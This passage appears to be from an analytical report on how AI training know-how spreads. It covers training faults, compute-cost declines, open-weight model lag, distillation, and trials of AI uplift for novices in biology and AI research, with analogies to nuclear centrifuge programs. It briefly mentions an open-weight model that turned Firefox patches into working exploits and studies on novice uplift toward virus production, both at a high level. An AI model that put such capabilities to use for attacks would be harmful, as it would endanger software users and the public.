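| Training kept slowing down | The fault appeared on any single server and grew with the planned length of the run, which pointed to the data-loading software | Went back to the software it had used for an earlier model |
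| The loss became noisy | The team remembered a similar fault from years before, when it had failed to shuffle the data properly | Shuffled the data in advance |
| After 1 trillion tokens, the model was worse than an older one little more than half its size | The team tested the main remaining difference between the two training setups | Corrected the code and started again |

The last fault was the most expensive because the team had to repeat 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens of training. SmolLM3 was too large for one chip, so the team had split it between pairs of chips and mistakenly given both parts the same random starting numbers. The loss looked normal, and the team noticed a problem only because it had saved test results from the older model at the same stage of training. It found and fixed the fault within a day.

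Those saved results were as useful as the balancing machine that showed Iraq's engineers why their centrifuge ran too slowly. A team training its first model would have no earlier results of its own to compare, but it can now use the checkpoints from Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon. Experience mattered most for the noisy loss, which the guide's team recognised. In the other cases, that team mainly measured carefully and ruled out causes one at a time. The guide now describes all four faults, so any other team can check for them, much as an Iranian technician could follow a written instruction to wear gloves.

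Loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly jumps, are harder to deal with. Sometimes the model recovers by itself, and sometimes the engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The K2 Team did this 40 times with its largest model, not counting routine restarts from the latest checkpoint. At one point the run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint and got past the problem only after the team went further back. The team deliberately gave its automatic monitor no rule against such repetition, so that repeated failures would prompt an engineer to decide how far to go back.

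Even a team following its own recipe could not predict which models would have trouble in training, or when. *K2-Horizon* describes four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The team had to roll back the 7-billion-weight model 43 times, but the 3.7-billion-weight model only once. Lessons from earlier work did not fully carry over either. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the team's previous model came in the first 40 percent of training. In the five larger K2-Horizon models, the share was only 43 to 67 percent, perhaps because the team no longer lowered the learning rate as training went on.

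DeepSeek had similar trouble, and the spikes returned even after it went back to a checkpoint. It traced them to extreme values in one part of the network and found two techniques that prevented them, though it says it does not fully understand why they work. Other developers can still copy both from the report. Khan's customers also had instructions without the reasons behind them, but an AI team can test much more cheaply whether a setting works for its own model.

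### Whether a small team could follow a recipe

Hugging Face calls model training a "learning-by-doing discipline". It expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. But it estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

These claims are compatible if newcomers can start from a design that others have already debugged. The guide recommends this and gives the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers started from DeepSeek's V3 design. Many of the countries in Kemp's survey also seem to have started from Zippe's published work on centrifuges.

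The estimate of two or three people may still be too optimistic. The team that wrote the guide had trained several families of models, so they may no longer notice everything a beginner would find hard. SmolLM3 is also small, and the team says that instabilities become more common in larger runs. Teams whose runs fail completely seldom publish a guide, so the open reports probably make training look more reliable than it is. A good test would be for a team to retrain one of the fully open models from the released files without help from the developers.

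### Inventing the next recipe

A developer that wants to lead has to find improvements nobody has published. Its researchers must judge which ideas are worth testing, and small experiments can mislead them. The K2 Team predicted that the data mix that did best in its trials with 1.5-billion-weight models would be the worst of three for a 32-billion-weight model. Intuition can also mislead researchers. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training material.

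Testing ideas at a useful scale is expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that experiments use most of AI companies' computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the same hardware can serve customers and train other models, but they show that the final run may account for only a small share of a developer's spending. Someone who copies the recipe avoids much of the cost of finding it, but would still have to pay for the research needed to find the next one.

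Skill is hard to separate from hardware because researchers develop judgment by running experiments, and a team with few chips gets little practice. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that better methods probably can't make up for having a tenth as much as competitors. The best cases for testing the importance of skill are therefore companies that had plenty of chips and still fell behind.

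### Meta's attempt to catch up

Meta, one of the world's richest technology companies, had trained several generations of Llama models before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Users and critics widely panned the new model, according to Fortune (2026). That June, Meta announced a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and it has since spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment. *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta also spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, and that the laboratory took nine months to rebuild Meta's model from scratch.

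Meta then released a series of models called Muse. The table's assessments of them come from *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026), *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026), and two Fortune articles, the second published in July (Fortune, 2026).

| Release | Model | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Widely panned |
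| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Competitive with the leaders in Meta's own tests, but not ahead across the board |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Behind the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding measure |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Level with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Meta |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Level with or ahead of its rivals' latest models in Meta's own tests |

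Most of these comparisons come from Meta, which benefits when they favor its models. Fortune writes that the company had manipulated an earlier model's published test results to make it look better than the version most users got. When Muse Wonder came out, Fried wrote that independent tests had yet to show whether the claimed advantages would hold up. If Meta's claims are roughly right, it went from a failed model to the frontier in about a year and a half.

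Meta's recovery would fit with experienced researchers having brought the missing skill with them. But their contribution is hard to isolate, as Stemmler's was in Iraq, because he also brought a bag of drawings. While it was hiring, Meta also replaced the leadership of its AI work and rebuilt its model. It trained Muse Wonder in a new data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Any of these changes could have closed much of the gap.

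Llama 4 suggests that money, chips and published recipes are not enough. Lack of practice does not fully explain this, because Meta had trained successful models before. The experienced people may have left, or rivals may have found newer techniques that Meta had not learned.

Bad management is another possible explanation. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* warns that a training organisation will fall apart if senior directors insist on results in their own areas before they allow a release. The article names no company, so it is not evidence about Meta. Hymans describes similar interference in national bomb programs.

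Elon Musk's company xAI may be another example besides Meta. Epoch AI judges that xAI probably used computing inefficiently to develop Grok 3 and Grok 4. This judgment is rough, but it also suggests that developers with large amounts of hardware differ in how well they use it.

Hiring can spread one person's knowledge to several companies. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, a prominent researcher, joined Meta in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after working at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Meta released Muse Wonder only seven weeks after the news, so Metz probably contributed little to it.

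### How scarce the experience is

Frontier training seems to depend on experience that only a few teams have. Meta fell behind despite its resources, and even experienced teams struggle with faults they can't explain. Published reports also leave out many of the decisions that mattered. A newcomer with the same chips would probably waste much of their computing time on mistakes that an experienced team would avoid.

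Others argue that such experience does not stay scarce for long. Epoch AI says methods spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a rival's technique from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. According to the essay on insiders' knowledge, AI companies have little "secret sauce", because models with published weights are not far behind even though their makers have less computing power and worse data.

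Free guides teach some of the lessons that are most expensive to learn by experiment. An earlier Hugging Face manual draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Few newcomers could afford to repeat those experiments.

The case for rapid spread is stronger for established laboratories than for beginners. The teams that reproduced reasoning models already knew how to train large models, and the academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 were presumably experts too. Epoch AI points out that leading companies also learn from their followers, by hiring their staff and reading their papers, so a follower can learn a great deal without narrowing the gap.

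Secrecy may slow the spread of good ideas, but they are hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and found that valuable methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories at the same time. Some are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, was one such idea.

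Knowledge of which experiments failed can save a rival months of work. Developers seldom publish it, and there is more of it, so it is harder to pass on by accident. But someone could write most of it down, as Hugging Face did, and a company that wants to keep its lead has good reason not to. In that case, the leader's protection is mainly secrecy, which a leaked document or a new recruit could break.

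## Falling AI costs and the time followers need to catch up

A developer that never obtains a leader's files can still match the leader's old results later, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. Enrichment also became cheaper, but over decades. In AI, a small company may be able to afford training within a few years that only the richest companies could afford at first. How long it has to wait depends on how fast costs fall and how much extra time it needs to learn the methods.

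### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It is hard to track over several years because old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100 percent on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 results.

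They then related a model's capability *C* to *F*, the number of operations in its training:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation brings, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family were built with the same methods, so they differed mainly in the amount of computation. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the most capable models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

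The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of four and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much.

A single pair of models gives a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth as many and scored higher on Epoch's index of general capability. Training efficiency therefore improved by at least 2.8 times a year between the two models, which is well within the range.

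*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a slower rate in small experiments. Patel and Han trained models with public datasets and recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

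Their experiments covered only the first stage of training and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4. This may explain much of the difference. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques bring little or no benefit in small training runs and become more valuable as runs grow. A follower with a small budget may therefore gain less from these techniques than a leader.

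Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, though computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which is less than five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released three years earlier. Methods have a smaller role in Ho and colleagues' figures. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that.

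Some of the progress comes from later stages of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. But reinforcement learning also uses computation, so o1's higher score required additional computation.

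Hardware costs have fallen more slowly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. That period ended before the current boom in demand for chips, which could have pushed prices either way.

### What a $100 million capability costs later

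Suppose a company spends $100 million on computation to train the first model with some new capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training a model with the same capability three years later would cost about $460,000 ($100 million ÷ 6³). This figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
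| None (bottom of Ho and colleagues' range) | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's small models) | $53 million | $28 million | $15 million |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million |
| 50 times (top of their range) | $2 million | $40,000 | $800 |

Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. At the old rate of 1.4 times a year, the $0.46 million would become about $0.16 million.

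The calculation covers only the computation for one successful run. A follower must also pay its staff, whose wages don't fall sixfold a year. If ten engineers cost $3 million a year, an illustrative figure, the total falls from $103 million to about $3.5 million, which is a thirtyfold drop rather than a 216-fold one. Most of the remaining cost is wages. The follower may also have to buy or make data.

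Failed runs also become cheaper. A team that wastes two full runs before succeeding spends an extra $200 million if it tries in the first year, but less than $1 million if it tries in the fourth. A follower can then afford to learn by trial and error, which was very expensive for the leader. Centrifuge engineers did not see the cost of crashed rotors fall in this way.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the follower knows the newer methods and can use them. A team working with three-year-old methods would still need $100 million. Discovering new methods also takes both researchers and computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the number of researchers without buying more chips speeds up progress by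 only about 46 percent.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects, adapting the idea from earlier work on data efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance over time, so a leader advances even if its spending stays the same.

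They describe three groups: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic teams with small ones. At first nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investors are the first to train one, followed by the mid-sized companies and eventually the individuals and academic teams. By then the large investors have much better models, and the order of the three groups has not changed.

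Leaders may pull further ahead, because they have been raising their spending and no longer publish many of their methods. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million to train GPT-4 three years later. But followers can catch up if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a more accurate program has little practical advantage.

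Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that people can use only the capabilities they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that this leaves out theft, paid access and the public release of weights. Public release matters most for people who lack the skill to train models.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

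The lag depends on the date on which it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the figure then grew by a day every day because no open-weight model had beaten it. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

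The lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI finds a larger gap on private tests plausible, because makers of open-weight models may work harder at raising their scores on public ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

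| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model on a broad index | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model on the same index | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Average on a broad index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
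| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The private and cybersecurity tests probably better indicate what a misuser could do, since a developer can raise a public score without making the model much more useful. Open developers came closest to the frontier in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. They think two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models. If they are right, the practical gap may have narrowed even though the measured gap has not.

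All of these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes public, but companies use their best models internally first. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind their public ones.

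### How distillation shortens the lag

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the good answers. This can replace some of the work of hiring experts to write examples or running experiments to find out which examples help. The follower's model may also gain skills that the leader's engineers never described in a paper, and the follower doesn't have to understand how the leader produced those skills.

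A follower that distills a stronger model doesn't pay to train the stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because including them would make training methods look more efficient than they are. But the follower still saves that money, so the cost of catching up may fall faster than the cost of training a model independently.

Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but can't by itself put the follower in front, because the follower can't copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. It also requires access to the leading model, which a company can refuse to customers who seem to be collecting training data. A model trained this way may learn the kinds of answers it was shown and do worse on unfamiliar problems. That would fit the larger gap on private tests, but so would other explanations.

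Distillation of the newest model also cannot fully explain a short lag. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 after only 64 days, while Meta's new laboratory needed nine months to rebuild its model. Moonshot had probably done most of its training before Fable 5.1 came out, so the 64 days reflect the gap between two experienced developers working at the same time. A newcomer starting from nothing would take much longer.

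### A lag does not keep followers below a danger line

The lag between open-weight models and the leading ones gives only temporary protection if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a weapon. If the leader reaches that level in January and a follower is always four months behind, the follower's model will be just as dangerous in May as the leader's was in January, even though the leader has a better model by then. The lag is more reassuring if the danger comes from having the best model, as it might in a contest between two armies.

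OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. By the following April, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had reached 151.6, while OpenAI's best model was at 159.4. Kimi was still well behind the frontier, but anyone could now download a model that scored higher than GPT-5. The index measures general ability, not danger, but a follower can also reach a given level of a dangerous skill while still behind the frontier.

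Cybersecurity offers a more direct example. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 report on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, then the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, despite its lag of six to seven months.

A lag still gives defenders time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. As defences improved, a model would need to be more capable to be dangerous. This seems feasible for software, where a company can release a fix within days. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

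Some dangerous capabilities may also never need an expensive model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help with biological weapons. The general models needed for a given level of ability are also getting smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

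### Does the know-how gap stay the same or shrink?

The time before a follower can train its own model with a given capability has two parts. It has to wait until it can afford the computation, and it needs extra time to acquire the know-how. If the leader spent *C*, the follower has a budget of *B*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the total wait in years is

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g) + D

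where *D* is the delay from missing know-how. *D* might be fixed, because every follower has to go through the same learning. Or it might shrink, as developers build what they have learned into software, datasets and guides. The table compares a fixed delay of one year with one that starts at a year and halves every year after the leader's success. *C* is $100 million and *g* is six, and the delays are invented for illustration.

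| Follower's budget | Wait for lower costs | Total with a fixed delay | Total with a shrinking delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 1 year | 1 year |
| $10 million | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| $100,000 | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |

Know-how matters most for rich followers. A government that can spend as much as the leader is delayed only by the time it needs to acquire that know-how. A small group mainly has to wait for prices to fall, and if the delay from missing know-how shrinks, it will have almost disappeared by the time the group can afford the computation.

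The record of open-weight models looks more like a fixed delay. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In Raschka's list, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026, with no clear trend. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) starts from a single test on which the gap seemed on track to close on that date. Across 18 tests, however, the average lag was nearly flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

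Followers can be improving even when their lag stays the same, because the frontier has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the leader doubles its pace, a follower must also progress twice as fast to stay four months behind.

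The best evidence that the barrier is shrinking is that so much progress now comes in files anyone can download. Patel and Han got a 12-fold gain in efficiency just by switching to newer public datasets. The gain hardly depended on the training recipe, so a team could use the new data without mastering the newest methods. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Doubleword's example is a reason to distrust such extrapolations, and few tests of very long tasks exist.

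Leading AI developers still act as though they have know-how worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". But a company can redact only what someone has written down, so the redactions show secrecy and are little evidence of whether rivals lack hands-on skill.

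The lag figures are also a poor measure of know-how, because Moonshot and DeepSeek have less computing power than the American leaders, may learn from the American models' outputs, and choose when to release their own. A growing shortage of chips could hide a shrinking skill gap. A steady lag among experienced companies is weak evidence about a first-time team. The fixed delay probably describes the race between established developers better, while the shrinking barrier seems more likely for newcomers, who benefit most from free recipes and tools.

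Researchers could test whether the know-how barrier is shrinking by giving similar inexperienced teams the same budget in successive years and timing how long each took to reach the same capability. Each team would have to use only the tools publicly available in its year, and the researchers would have to adjust for the falling cost of computation. If the later teams still finished sooner, the barrier would be shrinking.

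## Experiments on whether AI can supply missing skill

A first-time team would need less experience of its own if AI could teach it the unwritten part of the work, or do that part for it. Researchers have tested this in laboratory biology, which is hands-on like the work in a centrifuge workshop, and in AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. In a 2025 biology trial, AI help made little difference to how many novices finished a series of laboratory tasks. In AI research, though, AI agents were choosing some kinds of experiment more efficiently than human experts by late 2026.

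### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial causes no known disease.

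The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone, without a teacher or written protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, with the safety filters switched off. By December 2026, most of these models were about a year and a half old.

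The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

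Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. This analysis suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. At least for these models and users, a modest benefit seems likely and a very large one unlikely.

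AI was more useful for getting started. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The trial ended after eight weeks, but a group without a deadline could keep going. People who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually.

The cell-growing results are also some evidence against the theory that people learn such skills mainly through personal contact. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so videos may convey some of what Collins thought people had to be shown in person.

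### Why high test scores and laboratory success diverge

The same models looked much more capable on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting with questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on the other 107. Hong and colleagues write that leading models beat experts on such tests, and they chose the models for their trial partly based on Virology Capabilities Test scores.

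Experts who write test questions include the details that matter, but a novice whose cells are dying doesn't know which details to mention and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet-only group but was no more likely to order the right things.

People also fail to get all the help they could from a model. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in work done entirely on computers, where the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Novices with AI still beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

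Using the models more may not help. In the laboratory trial, people who used them heavily were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Physical work also requires many steps in a row to go right. Someone with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right will complete ten steps without a mistake only 35 percent of the time. A test that scores each answer separately doesn't measure this. The participants could try again as often as they liked, but they could lose days to a failed attempt.

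The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt to make something dangerous, and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they worked alone for four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined group could recruit someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

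The computer-based biology study is probably the better comparison for a group trying to build a dangerous AI system. Training a model takes hardly any manual skill, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself instead of explaining them to a beginner.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

Developers must judge which experiments to run, and this judgment is one of the harder parts of their work to write down. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models from 2023 to 2026 on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and adjusting existing models. The problems are unpublished, so no model could have seen the answers.

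The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. This kept programming ability from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same chip time and the same AI coder, but no AI help with their ideas. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard.

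Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model's judgment by how much computation it saves:

compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score

A model that needs 10 hours to match what the expert did in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores doubled only about every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain was in speed.

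These results suggest that AI could help an inexperienced group a great deal. Beginners would presumably do worse than the best of several experts, so their multiplier would be higher than 2.3. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The group might not need a programmer either, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code as when a separate agent wrote it.

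But the problems were unusually tidy, because the models could check their progress against a reliable score. Real researchers often have to invent their own measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also harsh on the model, because the human experts could see their scores.

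The models also worked like beginners in some ways. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. The Glasgow physicists had to learn a similar patience from their Russian visitor.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final answers, and it found no component that was new to the scientific literature in either the tested models' answers or the human experts'. A lack of originality would matter more to a developer trying to lead the field than to one following others.

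TasteVal does not measure how well models decide which projects are worth starting, and they may be worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers with one another. Agreement is a weaker standard than TasteVal's, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

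Neither test involved a large training run. The faults that interrupted SmolLM3 appeared only when hundreds of chips ran together for days, so a test on one chip can't show whether an AI model would have found them.

### Tasks completed unaided at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures from its own research, which includes such runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the work its coding agents can do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

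| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI's researchers decided which tasks to give the agents, and the mix changed over the period. Some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over an earlier six-month period needed a person to step in at least once.

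The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

The agents were good at monitoring, which would help an inexperienced team because it is most likely to struggle with noticing that a training run has gone wrong. Their weakness at serving code matters less to a small group, which can tolerate a slow system. An agent that fails on OpenAI's own serving code might also manage simpler code.

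Monitoring a run is easier than repairing it, though agents can also do some repairs. The Rundown AI mentions a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, fixed and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Claude's repairs succeed. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

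OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". In interviews, they credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Whether an outsider would get the same help

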